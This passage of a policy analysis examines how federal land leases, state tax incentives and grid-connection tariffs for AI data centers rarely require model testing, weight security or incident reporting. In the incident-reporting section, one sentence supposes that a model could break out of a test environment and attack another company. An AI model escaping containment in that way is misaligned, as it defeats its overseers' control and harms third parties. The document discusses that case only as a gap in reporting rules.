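The Army tightened this term while it was trying to speed up. In June 2026, U.S. Army's *RFP for Enhanced Use Lease ("EUL") Opportunity Commercial Power Generation* (2026) offered seven eastern bases for power plants alone, with 50-year leases and a trigger of outages longer than four hours. In October, Assistant Secretary Mark Anderson said he had asked the Pentagon's acting head "how do we go faster", as Holland & Knight's *U.S. Army's Strategic Capital Initiative Gains Momentum* (2026) reports. In November, the trigger was one hour and the initial lease 25 years. The shorter lease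 also lets the Army revisit its terms 25 years sooner, when the tenant will have a lot of equipment on the land and will want to stay.

The other main terms deal with different risks.

| Subject | What the Army requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A US-organised bidder with majority US ownership and control, and a review of every bid for undue foreign influence | A foreign government gains a foothold on a base |
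| Suppliers | A list of domestic and foreign sources, and no prohibited foreign entities | Sabotaged equipment, or dependence on an adversary |
| Cybersecurity | Certification, plus rules for defence information, control systems and federal computers | Theft of military data, or an attack on the power plant |
| Classified work | A preference for isolated campuses fit for Top Secret work | Espionage |
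| Sale of the project | Army approval of any change of owner | A buyer that the Army would have rejected |
| Closing the site | A bond or letter of credit before the developer disturbs the land | An abandoned site |
| Water | No draws on aquifers, and no net use of water | Local shortages and opposition |

The bond avoids the weakness of a clawback against a special purpose vehicle. An independent engineer sets the amount, the parties review it every five years, and the developer gets no credit for the scrap value of its equipment. The Army must approve any assignment of the lease and will generally reject financing that limits its right to terminate. The Army could use bonds to secure other promises, but the bond in this request covers only the cost of clearing the site.

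The Army did not let bidders negotiate the substantive terms of its sample lease. Bidders can therefore estimate C before they bid, which Biden's order would not have allowed. Fixed terms also prevent a favoured bidder from privately negotiating its way out of a duty. But a developer with a good reason to object to one clause must either account for the risk in its bid or not bid.

The Army seems to keep three kinds of condition when it is in a hurry. The first kind serves its own mission, such as emergency power. The second comes from existing rules, so officials do not have to draft new ones. The supplier terms, for example, draw on battery restrictions that Congress enacted in defence authorisation acts and that may apply at every tier of the supply chain. The third removes obstacles to building. For example, the Army requires data center developers to assess local opposition and explain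 how they will respond (National Law Review, 2026). Safety testing of AI models fits none of the three very well. Testing a tenant's model does not help an Army base run better, and in 2025 the government had no settled testing rules that a leasing office could attach.

The Davis-Bacon Act, which sets minimum wages on federally funded construction, applies to covered contracts, including work that a developer performs for the Army in place of rent. It does not apply while the Army is only a landlord and no public money is involved.

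### Fort Bliss and Dugway

The Army's first data center offer, for four bases, had different priorities. U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the January notice, gives the aim as maximising the Army's financial return over a 50-year lease. Bidders had to propose their own plans for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*, and plan for at least 100 megawatts of on-site generation, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships. A security plan written by the bidder is a soft-coded term. It can suit the site, but the developer decides what to offer and the Army has to judge whether it is enough.

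The January notice also stated that the substantive lease terms were closed, but the Army reserved the right to waive any term of the request and to open further discussions after choosing a winner. The Army says its exclusive talks with Carlyle over Fort Bliss and with CyrusOne over Dugway Proving Ground, in Utah, are meant "to finalize lease and other terms". Those talks may cover only rent, utilities and construction dates. If they extend to the security terms, the Army will be negotiating those terms with no other bidders left.

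Bidders had only 33 days from the January notice, and the Army announced its choices a month after bids closed. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that officials wanted about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss in 2027 and expected the site to need three gigawatts by 2029, more than El Paso's electric utility can generate. Dugway would follow in the 2029 fiscal year.

Veronica Escobar, the local member of Congress, wrote to the Army secretary that Army representatives had told her the anti-terrorism and force protection assessments were not yet complete (Escobar (2026), in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*). These assessments judge how well a site could withstand an attack. The Army had already chosen a parcel beside the base fence, next to homes, and expected to finish the environmental review by the end of the year. Escobar opposes the location, so her description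 of the risks is partisan, but she was reporting what the Army had said about the assessments. The pressure for speed delayed the security checks until after the decision they should have informed, when an unfavourable finding would be expensive to act on.

Carlyle would use most of the data center's capacity for its own business, while the military would have a more secure portion. Military data would therefore get the strongest protection, and a frontier model in the commercial part might be no better protected than in any carefully run commercial data center.

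ProPublica's *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* reports that the Fort Bliss project was still only planned as of October. Infobae's *Tres centros de datos podrían emitir en Texas y Nuevo México* (2026) reports that the Army had released few details because it was negotiating with Carlyle. The evidence on the Army's data center terms is therefore limited to what it has asked for, and developers may get more lenient terms.

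### Air Force, Energy and Interior land

The Air Force left more of the lease terms to be negotiated with the developers it chose. In its *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025), it offered land at five bases, applied the size thresholds in Trump's July order, and asked for cash rent and first refusal on any power generated on the site. In its answers to bidders' questions, the Air Force said it expected the data centers to serve mainly commercial customers and that any military use would need a separate agreement.

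The Energy Department's four chosen sites have a longer history of secrecy. Oak Ridge and Savannah River do work for the nuclear weapons programme, the Idaho National Laboratory tests reactors, and Paducah used to enrich uranium. A data center there could benefit from the sites' guards and from staff used to handling secrets. But the department's 2025 request for information did not mention the security of model weights, and companies still had leases to negotiate in March 2026. Unless its lease says otherwise, a company could occupy a parcel outside the secure areas and meet roughly the same requirements as it would in a business park.

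Companies, rather than officials, are choosing many of the possible sites on Interior Department land. TechRadar's *The US wants to fill thousands of acres of public land* reports 35 pending proposals connected with data centers, based on land records tracked by the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group. Seventeen are for campuses and 13 are for supporting infrastructure. The developer Copia filed 16 of the 35 proposals, across five states, including one for 2,520 acres near Las Vegas. Valar Atomics has applied for a 9,000-acre site, which it would power with small nuclear reactors.

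Some of these applications will probably not lead to projects. TechRadar describes the permitting as lenient, but the Center for Western Priorities says the government needs a permitting framework before it approves any of them. If the department writes one, it could add security terms for every applicant at once. The demands so far concern environmental review, public input and payments to local communities. Public land near Las Vegas has no military fence, so a developer there would have to provide all of its own physical security.

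### Who may own and use a site

The Army's ownership rule has a clear threshold, unlike the investor term in Biden's order. The Army also reviews each bid for undue foreign influence, which catches cases the threshold misses. For example, a company could be 60% American-owned and still depend on a foreign lender or supplier that could pressure it.

The same statute allows leases to foreign-owned companies. In January 2026 the Army awarded a lease deal at Pine Bluff Arsenal to Hanwha Defense USA, a Korean-owned company that plans a $1.3 billion munitions factory. Pine Bluff is also one of the nine bases in the November offer, where the new rule would exclude a data center developer with the same ownership. The majority-ownership rule is therefore the Army's choice, and a later secretary could relax it.

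Two older federal systems also deal with foreign ownership. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review foreign takeovers of American companies and foreign purchases and leases of property near listed military sites. Separately, a company that needs access to classified information must show that foreign owners cannot interfere with how it protects that information. If it has foreign owners, the Pentagon can require safeguards. The strictest common safeguard is a proxy agreement, under which government-approved American citizens run the company and the foreign owner gives up nearly all control.

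The Army's rule applies to the bidder, but the bidder must find its own customers for the computing power. A fully American bidder could rent the machines to a company with foreign investors, or to a cloud operator that serves customers abroad. The Army's list of excluded parties would presumably rule out sanctioned firms and companies controlled by foreign adversaries. It would be less useful against a customer who looks legitimate but rents chips on someone else's behalf.

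Export controls give the government more leverage over foreign chip buyers than it has over US developers seeking federal land. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote packages of American AI technology abroad, with federal help in financing them, and companies had to include measures to secure the models and systems. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of advanced Nvidia chips, up to the equivalent of 35,000 each, to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. The main aim is to keep China from getting the chips or access to them. The government could ask for a lot because both buyers had few good substitutes for American chips, whereas a US developer looking for land has many alternatives. Even so, the published conditions concerned control of the hardware, and nothing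 suggests that they required anyone to test a model.

### What would protect model weights

RAND, a research organisation, published a scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that helps to show what these terms can and cannot do. It has five security levels, and each describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers who attack opportunistically, without much effort on any one target.
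- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: the ordinary operations of leading state cyber forces.
- Level 5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

Each level builds on the one below and covers the whole system that holds the weights. A thief can steal a copy from a researcher's laptop, a backup, or a supplier with remote access, as well as from a data center. RAND recommends, among other measures, keeping copies in few places, limiting how many people can reach them, and hardening the software staff use to work with them. Reaching Level 5 would take years of further work and probably help from the national security agencies.

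The Army's terms can strengthen one part of this defence. Fences and guards make it harder to break in, and the supplier rules reduce the risk of tampered equipment. The campuses that the Army most prefers would follow Intelligence Community Directive 705, the standard for rooms in which intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. It covers construction, access control and protection against eavesdropping. A developer aiming for Level 4 or 5 would value such a building. But if the developer keeps another copy of its weights in an ordinary cloud region, a foreign intelligence service can target that copy instead.

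A condition on land is therefore poorly suited to protecting model weights on its own. To be effective, a lease clause would have to go further than Biden's order did and cover how the developer handles the model everywhere. A company renting part of one campus would probably consider that out of proportion to the support.

### How personnel vetting works

RAND's third level includes insiders, and technical defences are weakest against people with authorised access. The government's main tool against insider threats is the security clearance. A company can get clearances for its staff only if a government agency, or a contractor working for one, sponsors it because the company needs access to classified information. The company then names the employees who also need that access.

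An employee seeking a security clearance fills in a questionnaire on past addresses and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and, for Top Secret, interview people who know the applicant. Officials then judge the results against 13 published guidelines, which cover topics such as foreign influence and financial problems. Automated checks continue after the clearance is granted, so a new arrest or large debt can prompt a review. The Energy Department issues its own clearances, Q for the most sensitive nuclear information and L for lower levels.

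Clearances normally require US citizenship, and many researchers at frontier developers are foreign nationals. If a lease required clearances for everyone with access to the model weights, a developer might have to move some of its best staff off its main models, and that loss could far exceed the value of the land.

A commercial tenant on a base would probably face lighter checks. The base can verify the identity of construction workers and technicians and look for criminal records before letting them in. These checks address theft and violence on the base, but they do not cover a researcher in San Francisco who can reach the same machines over a network. Since the Army does not promise to buy anything from the November projects, a campus fit for Top Secret work would have no staff with clearances until a government customer sponsored them.

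### What the cybersecurity certification covers

The Army's lease will include requirements under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's scheme for checking that contractors protect government information on their own computers. The scheme has three levels. Level 1 consists of 15 basic safeguards for routine contract information. Level 2 has 110 requirements for controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive material such as technical drawings. Level 3 adds 24 more to protect against well-resourced attackers. Companies assess themselves at Level 1, while the Pentagon's own assessors check Level 3.

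The certification covers systems that store, process or transmit the government's information, and systems that protect them. Weights that a developer trained with its own money are its private property and would not normally be covered, though they could be if the developer had trained the model on controlled defence data, for instance under a separate contract. Otherwise, a tenant could pass the assessment while storing its most valuable model on a system that no assessor had examined. Contractors often keep government information on a small, separate network to make certification cheaper, so the safeguards may not extend to the rest of the company.

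The other cybersecurity terms are similar in scope. Rules for industrial control systems protect the power plant's switches and turbines, and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act covers computers that agencies use or that others run for them. Extending the protection to model weights would require one more sentence defining them as covered information, and a developer willing to accept it.

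### Model evaluation and incident reporting

None of the Army's or Air Force's published solicitation notices mentions evaluating AI models. National Law Review's account of the November terms lists obligations on power, rent, financing, ownership, suppliers and community relations, but none concerning what a tenant's models can do. The sample lease could contain a minor clause that these accounts omit, but lawyers advising bidders are very unlikely to overlook a duty to let outsiders test a customer's models, so almost certainly no lease in these programmes requires such testing.

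The Pentagon's standard contract clause on covered defence information gives contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects such information, and the November lease includes requirements on the same subject. A tenant that lost military data would therefore probably have to report it. The clause would not normally apply if hackers stole a commercial model's weights, or if a model broke out of a test environment and attacked another company.

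An Army leasing office could not evaluate a frontier model itself, and at the time of bidding it may not know which developer will use the site. But the Army already requires disclosure down the supply chain before it signs. It could also require the landlord to identify every frontier developer on the site, pass on a duty to report serious incidents, and lose part of a bond if it rented to a developer that refused. Reporting would be the easier duty to start with, because it takes little work in an ordinary year and does not delay a release. Bidders for the nine bases have until January 18, 2027, to submit proposals, so the Army could still add such a term by amending the request before then, though this would cause some delay.

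## State and local subsidies: how bidding weakens conditions

The Army wrote one set of terms for all nine of its bases, so a bidder cannot use one base's terms to bargain for better ones at another. States and counties have no such protection. A company that wants to build a data center can ask several of them for offers and take the best one. Every condition a state attaches makes its offer look worse than its neighbour's.

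### Two states and one data center

Suppose two states, East and West, have equally good sites. The project is worth $100 million to East in wages and future taxes, and $98 million to West. Both states would like the developer to let outside experts test its models, which would cost the developer $10 million. Nearly all the benefit of testing would go to people in other states, so neither government counts it as its own gain.

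Both states open with a $50 million tax break and a testing duty, an offer worth $40 million to the developer after the cost of testing. West then drops the testing duty, which costs it nothing and raises the value of its offer to $50 million. East could match this by adding $10 million to its tax break, but dropping testing too is cheaper. The states then compete on money alone. West stops bidding at $98 million, and East wins by offering slightly more, which leaves it a gain of less than $2 million from the project.

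If East had insisted on testing, its best possible offer would have been worth $90 million to the developer, and West would have won. In the acceptance rule C < V − A, the value of East's subsidy (V) can't exceed $100 million and the value of West's offer (A) is $98 million, so East can only impose conditions that cost the developer (C) less than $2 million.

If a federal law instead makes both states require testing, West still stops at a $98 million tax break, and East still wins by offering slightly more and gains a little under $2 million. The developer pays for the tests and ends up with about $88 million instead of $98 million. A common rule therefore costs the two states nothing, as long as the developer cannot go anywhere else.

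Some conditions survive bidding. If a training programme for local workers costs the developer $5 million and is worth $8 million to East, East does better by keeping the requirement and adding $5 million to the tax break than by dropping it. Bidding removes the conditions whose benefits fall mostly outside the state, and safety testing is an extreme example.

### Evidence from past deals

In *Bidding for Firms* (2025), the economist Cailin Slattery treats subsidy competition as an English auction, in which bidders raise their offers until only one remains. She collected about 400 deals from 2002 to 2017. The average company promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years. Her model relies on knowing the runner-up in each contest, because the winner has to pay

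runner-up's subsidy + (company's profit at the runner-up's site − its profit at the winner's site)

If the runner-up offers $100 million and its site would earn the company $40 million more than the winner's, the winner must pay $140 million. A state with a better site can pay less than its rivals. In Amazon's search for a second headquarters, six places, including Atlanta and Chicago, each offered more than the two winning bids combined (Slattery 2022, earlier draft).

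According to *Bidding for Firms*, a researcher's summary of her own work in Microeconomic Insights, about half of the companies would have gone elsewhere if no state had offered discretionary subsidies. The combined value to companies and states would have been about 4% lower, because subsidies steer some projects to places that value them more. But the states paid $40 billion for $13 billion of gains, so as a group they would have been better off with a ban on these subsidies.

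The 4% gain probably overstates the benefit of subsidies, because the model assumes that every state judges correctly what a company is worth to it. The gain falls to about 1% after a conservative allowance for the consultants whom companies hire to run the contest. Governors facing re-election also pay more for a factory, which suggests that some bids reflect the governor's interests more than the state's.

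Slattery's results show that bidding uses up the surplus from which a state would have to pay for conditions. They do not directly show that states drop conditions to win, because she measures only money. Ossa, however, finds in *A Quantitative Analysis of Subsidy Competition in the US* that actual subsidies are closer to what cooperating states would choose than to an all-out subsidy war, though escalation would cause large losses. If he is right, states still have some room to attach conditions.

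Poor places have the least room to set conditions. *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) examines 543 deals and finds that counties with average wages below $40,000 paid more than $350,000 per promised job, while those with average wages above $100,000 paid less than $100,000. After a deal, the winning county had about 1,500 more jobs in the company's own industry than the runner-up, but there was no strong evidence of wider growth.

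Slattery and Zidar also describe Tennessee's $558 million offer to Volkswagen in 2008, which beat an offer of at least $386 million from Alabama for a similar site less than two hours' drive away. Tennessee may have had to offset some disadvantage, or it may have overpaid. Slattery's model assumes that states know each other's bids, but in practice much of what they know comes from the company. Slattery and Zidar warn that some companies may name implausible runners-up to push the bidding higher. A state that believes such a bluff could also drop a condition it could have kept.

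Many incentives do not affect the company's decision. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them. The median estimate was 23.5% in studies likely to overstate the effect and 3.4% in studies with no obvious bias, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* At 3.4%, the average package is not worth its cost.

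Slattery's figure of about half is much higher, mainly because she chose large deals in which states were known to be competing, while Bartik covers ordinary incentives. The largest data centers probably resemble her sample more than his. Where Bartik's figures apply, a state risks little by attaching conditions, because most of the companies would come anyway. The worst likely outcome is that they refuse both the money and the conditions.

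### Boeing in Washington State

In November 2013, Boeing was deciding where to build the 777X, a new version of its large twin-engine jet. It was considering offers from 27 states besides Washington, according to Governing's *Tax breaks and labor concessions at heart of multistate competition*. Washington Governor Jay Inslee called a three-day special session, and the legislature extended the state's aerospace tax breaks from 2024 to 2040. The Daily Herald's *State lawmakers pass Boeing 777X tax incentives* put the value at $8.7 billion. Inslee said Boeing would build the plane in Washington if its machinists' union also accepted a revised contract that included concessions, according to The Daily Herald's *Did extended tax break get Boeing to build 777X in Everett*.

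The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 5952* (2013) describes two terms that protected the public. The tax-break extension would lapse unless a manufacturer decided by June 30, 2017, to build a new model in the state, including its fuselage and wings. A lower business tax rate would apply to the new plane only while all its final assembly and wing assembly stayed in the state. Washington had created the tax breaks in 2003 to win the 787, but Boeing later opened a second assembly line for that plane in South Carolina. Inslee presented the tax-rate condition as protection against a repeat, according to Northwest News Network's *Inslee Lobbies Lawmakers To Extend Tax Breaks For Boeing* (2013).

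Inslee called the term a strict clawback, but it only ended future savings, and the official summary listed no requirement that Boeing repay what it had already saved. The reduced tax rate was 0.2904% of sales instead of the usual 0.484%, which saved about $19 million on every $10 billion of sales.

Boeing met both terms, but Washington still lost 8,800 aerospace jobs between 2013 and 2018, nearly four times as many as any other state. Aerospace employment in the rest of the country grew by 7%. The law's stated purpose was to "maintain and grow" the aerospace workforce, but it set no numerical target. A 2019 audit for the Washington State Legislature therefore could not establish whether the industry had met the goal. It also could not establish whether the tax breaks had determined where Boeing built the plane.

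Washington State Wire's *Democrats Add Performance Measures To Boeing Tax Breaks* reported that legislators later tried to add the performance measures missing from the 2013 law. By then Boeing had its tax-break extension, and the state had little left to offer. *2024 Tax Preference Review* (Van Moorsel and Lynn, 2024) found that employment in 2022 was 22% below its 2013 level and that there was still no jobs target.

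The disclosure requirement worked better. Aerospace companies must report how much they save from tax breaks, so the public knows that Boeing saved $230 million in 2018 (The Daily Herald, *Annual disclosure tax breaks saved Boeing 230M in 2018*). The legislature had also ordered an audit every five years. Reporting costs a company little, which is probably why such terms survive bidding.

Outside pressure eventually had more effect than either siting term. In 2020 the legislature repealed the lower tax rate for airplane manufacturing because the World Trade Organization had ruled against it. Boeing then moved all 787 assembly to South Carolina but also planned a new 737 line in Everett, so these decisions do not show how much the tax rate mattered.

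### Foxconn in Wisconsin

Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, announced in 2017 that it would invest $10 billion in a display-panel factory in southeastern Wisconsin and create up to 13,000 jobs. The state offered about $3 billion, mostly in refundable tax credits, which it pays in cash when they exceed the company's tax bill. The credits equalled 17% of eligible wages and 15% of capital spending. To claim them, Foxconn had to reach a minimum number of jobs set for each year.

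Foxconn missed the hiring minimum in 2018 and again in 2019, when the state counted 281 eligible employees against a requirement of 520. Wisconsin refused to pay the credits, and because it had not yet paid any, it had none to recover. In 2021 the two sides reduced the deal to at most $80 million, in return for 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment.

This kind of term can survive a bidding war. A company that expects to keep its promises only has to wait for the money, so C is small. The term is expensive only for a company that has exaggerated its promises. Washington's law would have caught a company that moved an assembly line, but not one that kept the line and cut the workforce.

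The village of Mount Pleasant and Racine County were more exposed, because they paid for land, roads and water mains before Foxconn had built much. Their main protection was Foxconn's promise to pay property tax as if the development were worth at least $1.4 billion, whatever it built. Microsoft later bought land in the area for a data center campus, which made the infrastructure useful, but local officials could not have counted on that when they signed.

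Both deals rewarded things a state can count, such as jobs, investment and the location of an assembly line. A state could apply Wisconsin's method to a safety duty by paying each year's credit only after an outside assessor had confirmed that year's tests.

### Sales-tax exemptions for data centers

Most states that compete for data centers use a simpler tool, a sales tax exemption for servers. More than 30 states offer one. AI developers buy new servers every few years, so they can use the exemption repeatedly. On $10 billion of equipment, Texas's 6.25% state rate would otherwise bring in $625 million. Legislatures write these exemptions into law, so any company that reaches the thresholds qualifies and the total cost has no limit.

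| Term | Virginia | Texas, standard | Texas, large projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $150 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| New jobs | 50, fewer in distressed areas | 20 | 40 |
| Pay | 150% of the local average | 120% of the county average | 120% of the county average |
| Length | To 2035, longer for the largest investors | 10 to 15 years | 20 years |
| Model testing or weight security | None | None | None |

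Virginia's legislative auditors put the cost of the state's sales tax exemption for data centers at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Texas's comptroller estimated that a similar exemption there would cost about $1 billion in 2025, after projecting roughly $130 million less than two years earlier. The current cost is probably higher in both states.

The thresholds hardly grow with the project. A Texas campus that buys $10 billion of equipment saves $625 million in return for 40 jobs, or about $15.6 million per job. The average deal Slattery studied cost about $107,000 per promised job.

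No state's exemption appears to require safety testing or protection of model weights. The two-state example predicts this, but legislators may never have considered such requirements, since most of these laws predate the concern about frontier models. An exemption is better suited to these requirements than a land lease would be, because the state can deal directly with the companies that buy the chips. Virginia already signs a memorandum of understanding with each company that claims its exemption, and a data center's tenants can qualify too. The requirements would still not cover a developer that rents computing power from a cloud operator.

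Whether companies would accept more conditions depends on how much they need the exemption. Virginia's auditors estimated in 2019 that about 90% of the investment using the exemption would not have come to the state without it, far above Bartik's range. That is plausible for equipment that costs billions and can run almost anywhere, but the estimate applies only to repealing the exemption while neighbouring states keep theirs. Virginia could instead keep the exemption and add a duty that costs companies less than they gain from the state's other advantages, such as its dense fibre network and existing customers.

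Slattery's results suggest that those advantages are considerable. In her model without subsidies, Texas and Virginia keep all their companies or gain some, while many states in the Midwest and South lose most of theirs. Most of the deals she studies are not for data centers, so this is only suggestive, but Texas and Virginia, the two states with the most to offer, seem to be asking for less than they could. Her results also explain why a truce would be hard to sustain, since the states that would lose companies have no reason to join.

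Federal law could limit bidding between states and localities. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* would require developers on federal land to pay an amount equal to the state and local taxes they avoid. A companion proposal would bar companies that take federal money for data centers from accepting state or local tax breaks.

### The local backlash

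Data centers have since become unpopular enough to change what companies offer. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new ones in August 2025. Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Legislators have also tried to cut back the tax breaks, with mixed success. Georgia's governor vetoed a bill to suspend the state's exemption in 2024. In 2025, Minnesota ended its exemption for electricity used by large data centers but extended the one for equipment.

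The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that the largest technology companies were promising to take fewer tax breaks, keep fewer secrets or pay host communities more (*Facing Pushback on Data Centers, Tech Giants are Promising Hosts More Money*). These promises are weaker evidence than signed contracts because they came just before elections for 36 governorships, when companies had a strong reason to sound generous. Less secrecy would still help a government attach conditions to the right company.

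Some data center companies have already funded local projects. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) lists a $15 million animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas, from Compass Datacenters and a $10 million donation from OpenAI, Oracle and others for a recreation center in Saline, Michigan. The donation is about 0.02% of the $43 billion cost of the nearby data center. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint has proposed paying every household $10,000 if it can build a data center for Amazon, which some residents call a bribe. Maryland's energy office told counties to draw up "wish lists" for developers.

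Unlike a gift, a community benefit agreement is a binding contract, made before construction, in which a developer promises certain benefits to a local government or community groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fair AI-Fueled Data Center Development for Communities* (2026) argues that such agreements work when they have numeric targets, secured funds, independent monitoring and real means of enforcement. Boeing's tax law had no numeric target for jobs, while Foxconn's credits had one for every year. Secured funds matter most when the signatory only owns the site, as the companies in Lancaster's draft agreement do.

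The local government's leverage in these negotiations comes from its power to refuse permission to build, not from money. V in the acceptance rule becomes the value of being allowed to build, and opposition elsewhere lowers A. In the two-state example, if West imposes a moratorium, East has no rival. East could then insist on the $10 million testing duty and pay no subsidy, as long as the site is worth more than $10 million to the developer. East benefits even if its own residents don't object to data centers.

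Local opposition has given more bargaining power to governments whose sites a company badly wants, especially sites with power available soon, for which utilities set their own terms. It has not done so everywhere, because companies can still look for a county that wants the tax revenue. Slattery and Zidar's figures suggest that poorer counties will keep paying the most to attract them.

Greater bargaining power has not been used for AI safety either. Residents near a data center ask for lower bills, less noise, tax revenue and a share of the money. They have no particular reason to use their leverage to demand model testing, which would protect people everywhere. A state government might demand it, if the law lets the state set conditions as a funder that it may not set as a regulator. But a company can escape those conditions by giving up its tax break, much as Boeing avoided the conditions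 on federal loans by turning them down in 2020. To bind such a company, a state would have to attach the safety duty to the permit instead.

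## Grid connections and large-load tariffs

A developer that loses one state's tax break can usually find another, but a large grid connection is harder to replace. Several regions have little spare power to sell, and a company loses money every month its chips sit idle, so an early connection can be worth more to it than a subsidy. *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*, from the environmental group NRDC, describes "speed to power" as often the biggest constraint on data centers. Utilities and regulators already attach many conditions to connections, but nearly all of them concern money or grid reliability.

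### The queue and who controls it

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts. Engineers then study whether existing lines, substations and power plants can serve the new load. If they can't, the developer has to wait while someone builds more. According to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*, this can take years, and federal regulators want to cut it to 90 days.

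The problem is most visible at PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid across 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that in November 2026 PJM proposed to study data centers and new power plants in a single 12-month process. PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, so even on this faster route a developer would get its results around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Some of the requests ahead of it may not be serious, because a developer can ask several utilities to supply the same project.

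Four kinds of organisation share the decisions.

| Organisation | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Utility | Builds the connection and proposes the terms of service |
| State utility commission | Approves retail rates and sets rules on who loses power first in an emergency |
| Grid operator, such as PJM | Studies the effect on the regional network and secures enough generating capacity |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales |

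State and federal officials disagree about where FERC's authority ends. FERC has historically had no power over the connection of large customers, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright argued that it has power over customers that connect directly to interstate transmission lines. A government that wants to attach a condition to a connection therefore has to establish which regulator may impose it.

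### AEP Ohio's minimum bill

A tariff is a published set of rates and terms that a regulator approves and that applies to every customer of a given kind. Many utilities now have a separate tariff for very large customers. RMI, an energy research group, reviewed 65 of these large-load tariffs and found that 22 set a minimum contract length and 24 set a minimum monthly payment.

AEP Ohio's large-load tariff is among the best known. The utility stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in 2023 because its transmission lines could not carry the added load, and in July 2025 the state commission approved the tariff, which would let it resume. A new data center larger than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The contract lasts up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four years. The customer must also show that it can afford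 the commitment, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels.

AEP Ohio's minimum charge covers only the delivery of electricity, because the utility owns wires but not power plants. If a developer reserved 500 megawatts at a hypothetical delivery charge of $10 per kilowatt per month, it would pay for at least 85% of that capacity, or 425,000 kilowatts, which comes to $4.25 million a month.

| Power the site actually draws | Yearly charge without a minimum | Yearly charge with the 85% minimum |
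|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | $60 million | $60 million |
| 200 MW | $24 million | $51 million |
| None | None | $51 million |

Over eight years at full rate, the developer would owe at least $408 million. An exit fee equal to three years of minimum payments, for example, would be $153 million.

These sums would deter a speculator who reserved 500 megawatts in the hope of finding a tenant, but they matter much less to a frontier developer. At the cost per megawatt of the campus in Saline Township, a 500-megawatt site would cost about $15 billion, and the annual minimum bill would be about a third of 1% of that. Like Wisconsin's tax credits for Foxconn, the tariff mainly penalizes companies that exaggerate their plans. A utility's queue could therefore shrink after it adopts such a tariff even if no serious projects have gone elsewhere.

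Tariffs are also harder to amend than Intel's subsidy contract was. A utility can't privately excuse a customer from its tariff, because the regulator must approve any change or special contract, usually in a proceeding that other customers can join.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's jurisdiction, so the state can write more of the rules. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers new customers of 75 megawatts or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose their backup generators. Those that connect after 2025 must also install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency, and the operator can tell them to switch to their own generators.

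Curtailment need not be a heavy burden, though it sounds like the harshest of these terms. If the operator cut a site off for 20 hours a year, the site would lose about 0.2% of its running time. A developer can also save its progress during a training run and resume later, although a sudden loss of power is more disruptive than a planned one.

The customer must also disclose whether it is pursuing another similar request whose approval would lead it to change or withdraw this one. This makes it harder to bluff about a rival site, as some companies may do when seeking subsidies, and gives officials some information about A in the acceptance rule. No state appears to require the same disclosure from companies that ask for a tax break.

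### FERC's orders on data centers

Some developers build next to a power plant and take electricity directly from it, which lets them avoid part of the queue. Such a site may still depend on the wider grid when the plant breaks down, and FERC and PJM have had to settle how much it should pay for that backup. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer four kinds of transmission service for these sites, according to a legal alert published by Mondaq:

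- full network service, on the same terms as any other customer
- interim service, which PJM can interrupt, for a site still waiting for full service
- a guaranteed connection of a fixed size, smaller than the site's total demand
- a cheaper connection of a fixed size that PJM can interrupt

For example, a 500-megawatt site beside its own power plant might reserve and pay for only 100 megawatts from the grid. It would have to stay within that limit even if the plant failed. FERC largely upheld the order in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026).

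Meanwhile, the Energy Department had proposed on October 23, 2025, that FERC adopt broader rules to make the connection of large customers "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their existing terms within 60 days or propose new ones, rather than issuing a national rule. The operators had to address how they study requests, who pays for upgrades, and what they offer customers willing to cut their use.

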